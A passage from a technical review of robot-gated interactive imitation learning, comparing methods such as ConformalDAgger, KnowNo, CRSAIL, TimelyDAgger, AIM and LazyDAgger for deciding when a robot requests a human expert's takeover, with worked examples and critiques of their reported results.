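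Dividing by p also makes the width less steady. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues tested this on Amazon share prices, aiming for 90% coverage. The algorithm saw the true price only 10% of the time. With a small step size and a simple forecasting model, the correction raised coverage from 87.6% to 90.3%, but the average interval grew from about 17 to 47. With a step size ten times larger, the corrected version covered 93.7% with an average interval of 425. Because p was constant here, dividing by it was the same as choosing a larger step size. The two differ only when p varies from step to step, as it does once the robot starts making requests.

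#### A change in the expert's behaviour

In the main experiments, an expert changes strategy after the robot has learned from her. In simulation, an arm carries a cup to the expert's preferred goal, and a program plays the expert. The policy is first trained on ten demonstrations, then retrained after each of a series of interactive episodes. At episode 5, the expert switches to a different goal.

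Before its goal changed, the expert supplied actions at about 20% of steps under ConformalDAgger, the rate of random interventions built into the experiment. In episode 5 the share rose to about 60%. It stayed near 30% under EnsembleDAgger, which combines disagreement among several policies with a classifier for unsafe states. The policies had all learned the old goal, so little disagreement was to be expected. After the change, the expert's action fell outside ConformalDAgger's interval at no more than 40% of steps, and later at about 20%. For EnsembleDAgger, with an interval of three standard deviations, the corresponding figures were 100% and 40%. ConformalDAgger's policy also ended up closer to the expert's new behaviour. Its later error rate of about 20% is still twice the 10% that Zhao, Simmons and colleagues aim for in their other experiments.

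In another experiment, the goal moved gradually, in three stages. ConformalDAgger requested more help than EnsembleDAgger at the middle stage and about as much at the other two. The methods behaved similarly when the expert did not change and when the robot started from a new position. The new starting position is closer to the problem that takeover gates usually address. The evidence for adapting the interval is therefore strongest for a changed expert and weak for unfamiliar states.

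In a test on a physical arm, the robot wiped a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. Its policy was trained on 50 demonstrations of a straight wipe, and the human operator then switched to a zigzag. Over 25 interactive runs, the robot using ConformalDAgger requested feedback covering up to about 35 time steps when the operator changed strategy, far more than when the operator did not. EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger increased their requests only slightly. LazyDAgger's requests followed a pattern similar to ConformalDAgger's but did not occur reliably in every episode. Judging by the recorded paths, ConformalDAgger's retrained policy produced a more distinct zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's or SafeDAgger's.

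#### The threshold that remains

The error rate α determines how wide the interval is, and a separate threshold, τ, determines how wide it must be to trigger a request. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues tuned τ by hand to 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on the robot. They chose the simulated value to produce some requests, but not too many, in the episodes before the expert changed. The gate therefore still depends partly on an informal request budget.

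ConformalDAgger adapted to the changed expert with every τ from 0.03 to 0.15, but the choice greatly affected the expert's workload. At 0.03, the robot requested help at 70–80% of steps in the first episode, before anything had changed. At 0.18 and above, it could fail to register high uncertainty and depend on the expert to intervene unprompted.

Quantile tracking can also keep to a request budget, although the ConformalDAgger paper does not use it that way. The following derivation is an extension of its update rule. Let q be the entry threshold itself, and replace err with a request indicator that is 1 if the warning score exceeded q and 0 if it did not. After each step under the robot's control,

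q(t+1) = q(t) + γ·(request(t) − α).

Each request raises the threshold and each step without one lowers it slightly, so the average request rate settles at α by the same argument as before. No correction for missing labels is needed, because it is always known whether the system made a request. With scores between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, this rule would have kept the request rate over the 5,847 robot-controlled steps of ThriftyDAgger's peg insertion run within 0.19 percentage points of the 1% target. The actual rate in that run was 1.44%.

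The two versions respond in opposite ways when the robot does well. If the robot's actions match the expert's, the tracked interval narrows and requests become rarer. If the threshold tracks requests instead, a long period without any lowers it until some harmless state triggers one, because the request rate must return to α. Cai, Peng and Zhou's objection to preset intervention rates would apply fully to this second version.

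Later work on conformal methods addresses some of the weaknesses of tracking with few labels. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) incorporates prior knowledge while keeping the long-run coverage guarantee. Such knowledge would be useful to a robot that resets its interval every episode. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) sorts methods by the feedback they require, and one class needs only an occasional report of whether the true answer fell inside the set. For a robot, an expert could provide this feedback by sometimes confirming that an action was acceptable, without demonstrating a better one.

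### Failed tasks

An expert probably cares more about failed tasks than about whether their own action falls outside an interval. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which lets the user set the tolerated failure rate directly. It works on plans rather than individual movements. A language model proposes several possible next steps and assigns each a confidence. If the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the options might include one for each bowl. The robot keeps every option whose confidence exceeds a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses. This is less work for the person than a takeover, because they only answer a question and the robot carries out the answer.

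The threshold comes from conformal calibration. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example situations, label the correct option in each, and record one minus the model's confidence in that option. For a tolerated failure rate of 15%, the basic rule takes the 341st smallest of these values. If this value is 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.08. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.05. Two options remain, so the robot asks for help. A user who tolerates more failures might get a minimum confidence of 0.40 instead, and the robot would then put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

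The set contains the correct option at least 85% of the time. When it does, the robot either carries out that option because it is the only one in the set or asks the person to choose. The robot fails only when the set omits the correct option, so it fails at most 15% of the time. Ren and colleagues calibrate at a slightly stricter level, because an unlucky sample of 400 examples could otherwise give a threshold that is too lax for every later task. With this adjustment, the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

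Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. If the set contained the correct option 95% of the time at each of five independent steps, all five would be correct only 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues instead score each example plan by its lowest confidence in any correct step and calibrate on those scores. Like taking the highest warning score of a whole run, this makes the tolerated rate apply to the whole task. It also doesn't require the steps to be independent, which matters because the robot's earlier choices affect which situations it reaches later.

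In a test with a physical arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, the target was 75% success. Over 50 trials, the plan was correct in 76% and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, it completed the task in 38%. To reach the target, it needed help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which added up the model's confidences without calibrating them, the robot needed help at 72% of steps and in every trial to achieve the same rate of correct plans.

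Those 92% of trials show that a user who chooses the error rate first gives up control over the number of requests, which depends on how ambiguous the instructions are and how good the model is. In a separate kitchen task with a target of 85%, plans were correct 87% of the time with both language models, PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. A person who cannot answer that often has to accept more failures or wait for a better model. *LBAP* (2024) tries to improve the confidence scores by also checking whether each option is feasible. Scores that separate right from wrong options more cleanly should allow fewer requests at the same failure rate.

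The guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can carry out each step and that the person always answers correctly. In the kitchen experiment, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed at steps it had planned correctly. This is a serious gap for imitation learning, where a takeover usually corrects the execution of a movement, which KnowNo assumes will succeed. The situations must also come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours, which the counts of help during the task do not include.

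### Distance from the demonstrated states

In the last method, α behaves more like a starting request rate than an error rate. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) introduces CRSAIL, which measures the distance from each state the robot visits to the fifth-nearest state the expert has already labelled. A large distance means the expert has labelled few similar states. After the first round of training, the robot runs its policy without help, and the system sets a distance threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the distances it observes. From then on, the expert labels every state beyond the threshold.

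The paper calls α a miscoverage rate, the usual term in conformal prediction. But the expert labels every state above the threshold, so α is the share of states that would need labels if nothing changed. Firouzkouhi and colleagues used values of 0.93 to 0.95. The expert labels far fewer states than that, because each new label reduces the distance from similar states to the labelled data. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a cylinder to a target, the expert labelled between 20% and 38% of the 2,000 training steps with α set to 0.93, depending on the number of initial demonstrations.

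Lower settings saved labels but risked stalling. At 0.5, the policy reached the expert's level in 60% of runs for most initial dataset sizes, and at 0.91 and above it did so in every run. The conformal guarantee does not strictly apply, because the policy changes and successive states are correlated. Firouzkouhi and colleagues describe the guarantee as an idealised reference and treat α as a setting to tune.

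They compared the number of labels with DAgger's on three simulated control tasks. Each figure in the table is an average over 25 runs.

| Task | CRSAIL, share of DAgger's labels | ThriftyDAgger, share of DAgger's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Pushing a cylinder | 28.3% | 64.5% |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 27.6% |

CRSAIL used about a third more labels than ThriftyDAgger on the hopping task. The expert in that task usually falls after a few hops, so its demonstrations include states that lead to a fall, and being close to a demonstrated state is poor evidence that the robot is safe. On the other two tasks, CRSAIL reached rewards similar to the expert's with far fewer labels than ThriftyDAgger. Some of that difference may be due to tuning, since the ThriftyDAgger budgets were the smallest that allowed most runs to succeed, and they were as high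 as 40% in the pushing task.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues set their threshold once and keep it fixed. When they tried recalibrating it periodically, the request rate largely stopped falling, because the threshold dropped as the policy improved. Regular recalculation may also partly explain why ThriftyDAgger's request rate did not fall on peg insertion. A fixed threshold requires a score that keeps its meaning during training. A distance between positions and velocities does, but the output of a network retrained after every episode may not. Distances between camera images would also be harder to interpret than distances between the states in these tests, which were each described by 9 to 23 numbers.

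The expert provides the labels after the episode ends, so there are no handovers and no switch latency. But the robot gets no help while it is running, so this rule cannot prevent a failure in progress. The experts in all three tasks were trained programs, which can give the correct action for any recorded state. A person might find it hard to say exactly how she would have steered an arm at a single recorded moment, so needing fewer labels may not save her time.

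## Adjusting the threshold after seeing what the expert did

A gate can meet a request budget or a tolerated error rate and still call the expert at moments that make poor training data, because neither target depends on what the robot learns from a takeover. Another group of methods adjusts the threshold based on the takeovers it produces. The threshold drops if the expert's corrections suggest that she took over too late, and rises if they suggest that the robot could have carried on. These adjustments determine the request rate.

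A robot may open a drawer reliably but fumble the object inside because it lies at an unfamiliar angle. If the expert takes over at the start, she spends much of the recording opening the drawer, which the robot can already do. If she takes over after the robot has knocked the object over, the recording begins with her fixing the mistake and may leave out the approach that the robot got wrong.

TimelyDAgger (Zhao, Li and colleagues) defines one takeover time as better than another if the retrained policy succeeds more often. The comparison holds fixed the robot's policy before retraining, the episodes in which the expert helps, the number of expert actions kept for training and the training procedure.

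### TimelyDAgger's feedback rule

TimelyDAgger uses a quick sign of whether each takeover came early or late, because retraining a policy to test every threshold would be too slow. It starts from the threshold calibrated on successful runs. The robot executes its actions in short blocks and checks the warning score before each block. If the score exceeds the threshold, the expert takes control and finishes the episode.

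The system then checks whether the expert's first block of actions began by undoing the robot's last motion. If the robot was moving forward and she immediately moves it back by more than a set tolerance, the robot had probably gone wrong before she took over, and the system should request the next takeover earlier.

It also compares her actions with the ones the robot would have taken. While she steers, the robot's policy keeps predicting an action for each state without executing it. If the predictions stay close to her actions throughout the block, the robot could probably have continued for a while, and the next request can come later. A reversal takes priority, because agreement after the expert has repaired the situation doesn't show that she came too early.

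The result is a cue y, which is +1 for "ask earlier", −1 for "ask later" and 0 if there was neither a reversal nor agreement. The entry threshold γ then changes according to

γ ← γ·exp(−βy),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose γ starts at 2.00 and β is 0.1.

1. The robot pushes a connector against the edge of a socket, and the expert first pulls it back. The cue is +1, and the threshold falls to 2.00 × 0.905 = 1.81.
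2. In the next episode, she again has to pull the connector back, although the robot's proposals match her actions after that. The reversal takes priority, so the cue is +1 and the threshold falls to 1.64.
3. The robot now requests help while the connector is still some way from the socket. The expert moves it forward just as the robot would have done. The cue is −1, and the threshold rises to 1.64 × 1.105 = 1.81.

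If she had instead approached from a different angle without undoing anything, the cue would have been 0 and the threshold would have stayed at 1.64. The threshold also stays the same after an episode without a request.

Each cue multiplies or divides the threshold by the same factor, so one early takeover exactly cancels one late takeover. The threshold therefore tends to settle where early and late takeovers are equally common, which may mean one request in every episode or one in every twenty episodes. A user who can handle only a certain number of interruptions has no way to set that limit, and still has to choose β and the two tolerances.

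The rule also corrects a low threshold more reliably than a high one. A low threshold causes early requests, which produce the cues that raise it. But if the threshold is so high that the robot fails without requesting help, there is no takeover to learn from, and the threshold stays the same unless someone notices the failures and lowers it by hand. All the states in a task share one threshold, so a late takeover at one stage also lowers it for every other stage.

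### How much the timing matters

Zhao, Li and colleagues tested takeover timing separately from the gate, using the drawer task with the object at an unfamiliar angle. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps. The researchers then retrained copies of the same policy on each set of recordings, with equal numbers of expert actions and the same training settings. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert took over immediately and 78% when she took over at step 80.

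This is good evidence that timing matters, but equal numbers of expert actions don't mean equal effort. Later takeovers leave fewer steps to record per episode, so collecting the same number of actions takes more episodes. If episodes lasted 200 steps and the limit was 3,000 expert actions, immediate takeovers would reach the limit in 15 episodes and takeovers at step 80 would reach it in 25. The expert would have to respond to ten more requests for the same amount of data. When switches are slow, some of the gain in learning requires more of the expert's time.

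The main comparison tested the complete method on 11 simulated tasks. In each, the policy learned from a limited range of object positions, angles or types and was then tested on new ones. The comparison used three vision-language-action models, with π0.5 on all 11 tasks and OpenVLA and X-VLA on two each, for a total of 15 settings. The alternatives were complete demonstrations without a gate, takeovers triggered by a predefined sign of failure, and Diff-DAgger. Each method supplied the same number of expert actions for retraining. The table gives the success rate on the new conditions after retraining, for selected settings and averaged over all 15.

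| Setting | Complete demonstrations | Takeover on failure | Diff-DAgger | TimelyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube-Green, π0.5 | 49% | 29% | 34% | 81% |
| Drawer, new object angle, π0.5 | 42% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| YCB-Object, π0.5 | 48% | 49% | 42% | 52% |
| PickPlane, π0.5 | 0% | 63% | 84% | 81% |
| StackCube-Green, X-VLA | 58% | 76% | 64% | 67% |
| Average of 15 settings | 49% | 47% | 52% | 70% |

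TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of the 15 settings, and the table shows the two exceptions. Its median lead over the best alternative was 12 points. In three of its wins the lead was 5 points or less, which could easily be chance, since the results have no error ranges.

The drawer task with a new object angle appears to be the one from the timing study. TimelyDAgger reached 66% on it, compared with 42% from complete demonstrations and 78% from the best fixed takeover step. The gate therefore seems to have triggered takeover at a better moment than the start of the episode, but not at the best one. Someone who knew which stage the robot struggled with could have done better by always taking over just before that stage.

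These comparisons test the warning score and the feedback rule together. To separate them, Zhao, Li and colleagues ran TimelyDAgger with and without the feedback rule on two tasks, StackCube-Green and the drawer with a new object angle. The version with feedback trained a better policy on both. But two tasks are limited evidence, and StackCube-Green was also where the full method had its largest lead. On many of the tasks, CRSAIL and another monitor, FIDeL, distinguished failed runs from successful ones nearly as well as TimelyDAgger's score did. They didn't use either monitor to collect training data, so it is unclear how much the feedback rule would help with a different warning score.

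The paper also tested TimelyDAgger on a physical robot, which picked up a cable, passed it from one gripper to the other and inserted the connector into a board. The policy had learned with the board in one position, and the team then moved the board to two others. With the same limited number of expert actions at each position, TimelyDAgger achieved the highest success rate at both, followed by human-gated takeovers and then complete demonstrations. This ranking fits the explanation, since complete demonstrations use many of the expert actions on picking up and passing the cable, while a late takeover uses some of them on realigning the connector. However, the results come from "selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method", and the paper does not explain the selection.

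### Limits of the TimelyDAgger experiments

In simulation, the expert was a program that Zhao, Li and colleagues assumed could complete the task from any state where it took over. A human expert may fail from a bad position, and the person's first movements may not reveal much about timing. For example, the person might back the arm away from an object to get a better view, and the system would treat this as a sign that it had asked for help too late. Human-gated takeovers were also simulated, using a rule that intervenes once a failure has begun, so they represent a person who always reacts late. An attentive person might do better than the 47% average.

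The expert also finishes every episode she enters, so TimelyDAgger has no exit threshold. To measure how well her effort is used, Zhao, Li and colleagues calculate the share of her actions that belong to the part of the task affected by the change and stay close to a reference demonstration. This share was 88% on StackCube-Green but only 25% when the drawer's handle had moved, probably because the difficult part of the drawer task came first and the expert then had to grasp and place the object as well. Returning control to the robot could remove those extra actions, but requesting help earlier or later cannot.

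TimelyDAgger also needs access to the policy's internal features, and it rebuilds the gate every training round, so threshold adjustments from one round probably don't carry over to the next. Li and colleagues argue that a gate should stay effective across rounds without recalibration and work with policies whose internals are inaccessible. Their progress estimate needs only video, so it avoids both restrictions.

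Another way to handle late takeovers is to change how the robot learns from them. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person as stepping in once the robot's accumulated error exceeds her tolerance, so a more tolerant person intervenes later. The training data include that tolerance alongside her actions. This suits human-gated systems, where the designer can't choose when the person steps in.

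### Learning a warning score from the expert's corrections

TimelyDAgger keeps its warning score fixed within a round and adjusts the threshold. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) of Cai and colleagues instead retrains the score, so a state scores lower once the robot handles it correctly.

Cai and colleagues object that a robot with a fixed uncertainty threshold, as in EnsembleDAgger, may fail to request help when it is wrong and keeps requesting help after it has learned what to do. In one simulated driving run, the car ahead of an inexperienced robot turns suddenly and the expert judges that a takeover is necessary, but the disagreement among the policies stays below the threshold. In another, a competent robot takes a curve correctly while the disagreement is above the threshold. The objection applies less directly to ThriftyDAgger, which recalculates its thresholds and also estimates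 risk.

AIM's score is a value function, a network that assigns a number to each combination of state and action. It learns from the states where the expert has acted. Her own action gets a target of −1, meaning that no takeover is needed. The robot's proposed action gets +1 if its squared distance from hers exceeds a limit, and otherwise gets no target. If she steers at 0.40, the robot proposes 0.10 and the limit is 0.02, the squared distance is 0.09, so the robot's action gets +1. If the robot proposes 0.35 after further training, the squared distance is 0.0025, so its action no longer gets a target. Her action at 0.40 still has a target of −1, so the score for the robot's nearby action tends to fall.

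A second training rule extends the score to states where the expert never acted. It moves the value of each step towards 0.99 times the highest value available in the next state, so a state that leads to trouble scores highly before it arrives. Without this rule, success on the driving benchmark fell from 82% to 57%.

Cai and colleagues describe the value function as imitating a person's decisions to intervene, but the paper includes no trials with people. The expert in their experiments is a trained network that intervenes whenever the action discrepancy exceeds the limit. The score therefore learns to predict a discrepancy rule much like SafeDAgger's, with some ability to look ahead, and it also flags large discrepancies that do no harm.

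The driving benchmark, MetaDrive, has 50 road layouts for training and 50 for testing, with heavy traffic. In the other benchmark, MiniGrid, the robot must open a series of doors to reach a goal and sees only its immediate surroundings. Every method could use at most 2,000 steps of expert involvement, and every robot-gated method started with two episodes under the expert's supervision. Cai and colleagues repeated each training run five times and tested the best policy from each run on 50 attempts without help.

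| Method | MetaDrive success | MetaDrive expert steps | MiniGrid success | MiniGrid expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 2,000 | 38% | 2,000 |
| The expert itself | 84% | – | 78% | – |

AIM nearly matched the expert on MetaDrive, and its lead over ThriftyDAgger was several times the variation between runs. In MiniGrid it did better with a fifth of the expert steps. Cai and colleagues claim a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency" in their abstract, and describe this on their project page as a 40% cut in takeover cost. But on MetaDrive the two methods used nearly the same number of expert steps in total. The 40% figure may come from AIM's success rate there, which was about 41% higher in relative terms.

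The benchmark gives less support to the claim that AIM's requests fall as the robot improves. AIM consulted the expert less often than ThriftyDAgger during the first 4,000 steps, but the expert's share of the whole run was slightly higher under AIM. If AIM's requests had fallen as much as they did on the simplified road, that share should have been lower. The clearest evidence of a decline therefore comes from that one simplified road. Cai and colleagues report using the same exit rule for all the robot-gated methods, so ThriftyDAgger probably ran without its requirement that risk fall below the median.

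They also tested how useful the takeovers were as training data, which is the criterion behind TimelyDAgger. They discarded the two supervised episodes and trained a policy from scratch on only the expert actions that AIM had requested. It performed almost as well as one trained on data from PVP, a method in which the expert watches continuously and decides when to step in. AIM's requests therefore produced training data about as useful as constant supervision did, at least with a programmed expert.

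### Learning from ratings of the requests

A gate that imitates the expert's interventions will also copy her mistakes. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan (2025) describe a gate that requested help at a safe moment in simulated traffic, probably because the people it had learned from were overcautious near hazards. Their method, AGSA, therefore asks the expert to judge each request. She says whether the state warranted a takeover, controls the car for four steps, and then says whether this intervention went better than the previous one. These judgements don't require her to react quickly.

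A separate gating policy learns from these answers. It estimates the long-term value of handing over control and of letting the robot continue, and requests the expert whenever handing over has the higher value. The designers don't need to set a threshold, but they still have to choose how long each intervention lasts. The robot learns to avoid whatever it did immediately before a request rather than to copy the expert's actions, so clumsy steering by the expert does it little direct harm.

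Xue and colleagues tested AGSA on students with little or no experience of MetaDrive, adding random control delays to imitate remote operation. The policy trained with AGSA completed 40% of test drives, compared with 19% and 17% for two methods in which a person watched throughout, and none for EnsembleDAgger. AGSA involved a person in 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, rather than all of them as in the two supervised methods. Participants also rated AGSA as less stressful and as requiring less concentration (1.6 out of 5, against 4.5 and 4.7).

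At four steps each, 7,900 steps amount to nearly 2,000 takeovers, or about one for every six steps the robot drove. That might be tolerable for someone already sitting at a keyboard, but unworkable for an expert who had to leave other work each time. Longer interventions reduced performance in separate tests with simulated experts. On one task, extending them from four steps to ten lowered the average score from 94 to 31. The comparison did not include ThriftyDAgger.

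### Learning whether the teacher can help

In *When and What to Teach*, a small language model attempts web tasks, and a stronger one, GPT-4o, acts as its teacher. The gate has to predict whether the teacher would succeed, because GPT-4o completes only 84 of 125 tasks on one benchmark and 73 of 150 on the other. Many requests for a demonstration would therefore produce nothing useful.

After the small model fails, the system finds similar past failures and calculates the share that the teacher solved, giving more weight to closer matches. Suppose three similar failures have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the teacher solved only the one with weight 0.6. The estimate is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30. This is below the 0.35 threshold used on the first benchmark, so the system does not call the teacher. If there are too few similar cases to make an estimate, it calls the teacher anyway.

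A test of the gate alone replayed 111 recorded failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve. With 85 requests, the gate found 35 of the solvable cases, a modest gain over the roughly 31 that random selection would have found with the same number. The full method also trims the demonstrations to their most informative steps, and it reduced teacher calls by an average of 22.6% across four comparisons. The number of tasks completed at the first attempt rose from 37.5 to 40.5 in one comparison and fell by 2 to 4 in the other three.

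The estimate improves only when the system consults the teacher. If the teacher fails on several tasks of one kind, the system stops requesting help with that kind, and the estimate will not reflect that a better teacher could now solve them. TimelyDAgger's threshold can similarly get stuck when it is too high to trigger any requests. Occasional random requests would provide the missing feedback in both cases, though some would be unnecessary.

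## Separate thresholds for taking and returning control in LazyDAgger

TimelyDAgger adjusts when the expert takes over, but the expert then keeps control until the episode ends. SafeDAgger returns control as soon as its classifier rates a state as safe, which can be after a single action. LazyDAgger requests help much as SafeDAgger does, but the expert stays in control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the expert's.

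### The case for few, sustained interventions

Difficulties in robot tasks usually last for more than one step. A gripper that has approached a ring from the wrong side needs to back off, turn and approach again. If the expert supplies only the first of these movements, the robot is still in a position it can't handle, and the gate switches control back to her a step or two later. If she keeps control until the new approach is under way, one takeover replaces several.

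Longer interventions may also improve the supervisor's corrections. She knows least about the scene when she has just taken over, and if every intervention lasts one action, all her corrections come from that moment. A longer intervention also records the route from the difficulty back to states the policy handles well. This argument is weaker than the one about the burden of switching, because DAgger learns successfully from labels for individual states, at least when a program supplies them.

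The drawback is that the expert performs some actions the robot could have managed, especially if control returns too late. A good exit rule therefore has to detect when the robot can manage on its own again.

### How LazyDAgger passes control back and forth

LazyDAgger uses two limits on the action discrepancy, β_H for handing control to the expert and β_R for returning it to the robot.

1. While the robot has control, a classifier like SafeDAgger's predicts whether the discrepancy exceeds β_H, and a score of 0.5 or more triggers a request.
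2. While the expert has control, the policy keeps proposing actions without executing them. After each of her actions, the system measures how far the policy's proposal was from it. Control returns to the robot only when this measured discrepancy is below β_R, which is normally smaller than β_H.
3. The system adds a little random noise to the expert's actions before the robot executes them, but records the actions she intended.

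Unlike SafeDAgger's exit rule, LazyDAgger's uses a measurement instead of a prediction, and its limit can be stricter than the entry limit. The measurement needs no extra work from the expert, who is already supplying actions. Hoque and colleagues note in their later ThriftyDAgger paper that measuring also keeps the classifier's errors from affecting the exit. Under SafeDAgger, a classifier that wrongly rates a state as safe can end an intervention.

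The stricter limit is a form of hysteresis, a standard technique in control engineering. A thermostat might turn the heating on below 18 °C and off above 20 °C. With a single setting of 19 °C, small temperature changes around that point would repeatedly switch the heating on and off. With two settings, the thermostat leaves the heating as it is between them. LazyDAgger likewise leaves control with the expert while the discrepancy is between β_R and β_H. When Hoque and colleagues ran LazyDAgger on the ring-threading task, they set β_H to 0.015 and β_R to a quarter of that, 0.00375.

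The noise addresses a side effect of long interventions. An expert who keeps control tends to stay on a good path, so her recording contains few examples of recovering from small errors, as with the kart-racing demonstrations that Ross and his co-authors used. With noise added, the expert might command a move of 0.30 to the left and the system execute 0.34. The robot ends up slightly too far left, and her next action corrects for it. The training data then contain the intended 0.30 for the first state and a correction for the next. The noise has to be small where clearances are tight, and a person may find it disconcerting that the robot does not quite follow her commands.

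### A score trace with one threshold and with two

In this example, a robot's warning score over seven steps is 0.4, 0.6, 0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.52 and 0.2. For simplicity, this one score stands for both the classifier's prediction and the measured discrepancy, and the entry threshold is 0.5. The table shows who acts at each step (R for the robot, E for the expert) under three exit thresholds. The burden follows the LazyDAgger formula, where L is the time lost in each one-way switch.

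| Exit threshold | Who acts | Control switches | Expert steps | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as entry) | R E R E R E R | 6 | 3 | 6L + 3 |
| 0.4 | R E E E R E R | 4 | 4 | 4L + 4 |
| 0.25 | R E E E E E R | 2 | 5 | 2L + 5 |

With a single threshold, the expert intervenes three times for one action each. Lowering the exit threshold to 0.4 merges the first two interventions, because the score dips only to 0.45 between them. Lowering it to 0.25 merges all three. Compared with the single threshold, an exit at 0.25 adds two expert steps and removes four switches, so its burden is lower once L exceeds 0.5. At L = 2, the burden is 15 with the single threshold, 12 with an exit at 0.4 and 9 with an exit at 0.25. With an exit threshold below 0.2, the expert would still have control when the trace ended.

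The real algorithm needs one more expert step than the table shows. The system can measure the discrepancy only after the expert has acted, so she also acts at the step where the score is 0.2, and the robot takes over at the next step. This brings her total to six steps and raises the break-even latency from 0.5 to 0.75.

The trace also unrealistically assumes that the scores would be the same whoever was acting. If the expert acts at the step that scores 0.45, she may resolve the difficulty and the score may drop at once. If the robot acts there, the next score may be higher than 0.55. The example shows how to count switches under each rule, but not how a task would unfold under each.

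### Results in simulation and on a physical robot

Hoque and his co-authors first compared LazyDAgger with SafeDAgger on three locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using a two-legged "cheetah", a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". The expert was a network that had already learned each task by reinforcement learning. LazyDAgger used 79%, 56% and 46% fewer control switches than SafeDAgger on the three tasks, an average reduction of 60%. The policies it trained performed about as well as those from the earlier methods.

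The next experiment used a simulated piece of crumpled fabric, which the robot had to smooth by gripping it at one point and pulling. This task is very different because each action is a complete movement and an episode contains only a few. LazyDAgger again reduced the number of switches but required some extra expert actions.

The last experiment was the physical fabric-folding task on a two-armed ABB YuMi robot. After training, Hoque and his co-authors ran ten trials of each method with a person available to intervene.

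| Totals over ten trials | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Control switches | 53 | 21 |
| Expert actions | 34 | 43 |
| Expert actions per intervention (approximate) | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Expert actions per successful trial | 17 | 5.4 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others, counting two switches per intervention. Both switch totals are odd, so the expert was probably still in control at the end of at least one trial under each method. Under SafeDAgger, most interventions must have been a single action. The expert gripped the fabric once, returned control, and usually had to take over again soon afterwards.

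Ten trials is a small sample, but the difference in success is large. If the two methods were equally good, a gap of at least this size would occur only about 2% of the time. This estimate accounts only for chance variation between trials, and a different threshold for SafeDAgger might have narrowed the gap.

### The latency at which longer interventions pay off

Because LazyDAgger saves switches and usually costs expert actions, which method is cheaper depends on how long a switch takes. Hoque and his co-authors summarise this with the cutoff latency, L*, above which LazyDAgger's burden is lower than SafeDAgger's. Setting the two burdens equal gives

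L* = (D_Lazy − D_Safe) / (C_Safe − C_Lazy),

where D is the number of expert actions and C is the number of switches in either direction. In words, it is the number of extra expert actions for each switch avoided. If LazyDAgger needs no more expert actions than SafeDAgger, it is at least as cheap at every latency and L* is zero.

For the physical fabric task, the expert performed 43 − 34 = 9 more actions and avoided 53 − 21 = 32 switches. The cutoff is 9/32, or about 0.28 of an action per switch. In ThriftyDAgger's formula, L covers both directions, so the same cutoff would be 0.56.

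| Task | Reduction in switches | Cutoff latency L* |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 79% | 0.0 |
| Walker | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |
| Simulated fabric | – | 1.5 |
| Physical fabric | 60% | 0.28 |

LazyDAgger was clearly better on the cheetah task, where the expert had fewer interruptions and no extra work. On the ant task, the expert performed 7.6 extra actions for each switch avoided. If SafeDAgger had made 100 switches on this task, LazyDAgger would have made 54, and the expert would have performed about 350 more actions.

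These latencies are measured in expert actions, whose duration varies widely between tasks. In the locomotion tasks, an action takes 0.05 seconds or less, so the ant's cutoff is under 0.4 seconds. Nobody takes over a robot that quickly or could steer a four-legged robot joint by joint, so this cutoff has little bearing on a human expert. Gripping and pulling fabric takes several seconds. If an action takes ten seconds, the physical cutoff of 0.28 corresponds to about three seconds per switch and the simulated cutoff of 1.5 to fifteen seconds. The smallest nonzero cutoff in the table may therefore be one of the longer ones in real time.

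A person watching the robot with her hands on the controls might well switch in under three seconds. For her, SafeDAgger would have had the lower burden on the physical task by this measure, but it would have failed eight times out of ten. The cutoff latency does not account for whether the task succeeds. Per successful trial, SafeDAgger needed 26.5 switches and 17 expert actions, while LazyDAgger needed 2.6 switches and 5.4 actions, so LazyDAgger had the lower burden per success at any latency.

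### Which change produced the gain

LazyDAgger set β_R equal to β_H in both fabric experiments, so those experiments do not support crediting these results to a gap between the entry and exit thresholds, the idea most associated with the paper. The only part of the new exit rule that remained was using the measurement instead of the classifier's prediction while the expert had control.

To see the effect of this change alone, suppose ten consecutive states are unsafe and the classifier recognises each one with 70% probability, independently of the others. Under SafeDAgger, the expert acts on seven of the ten steps on average, and the robot acts on the other three. The expert's steps are split into about 2.6 separate interventions on average, because the classifier's errors return control to the robot while the states are still unsafe.

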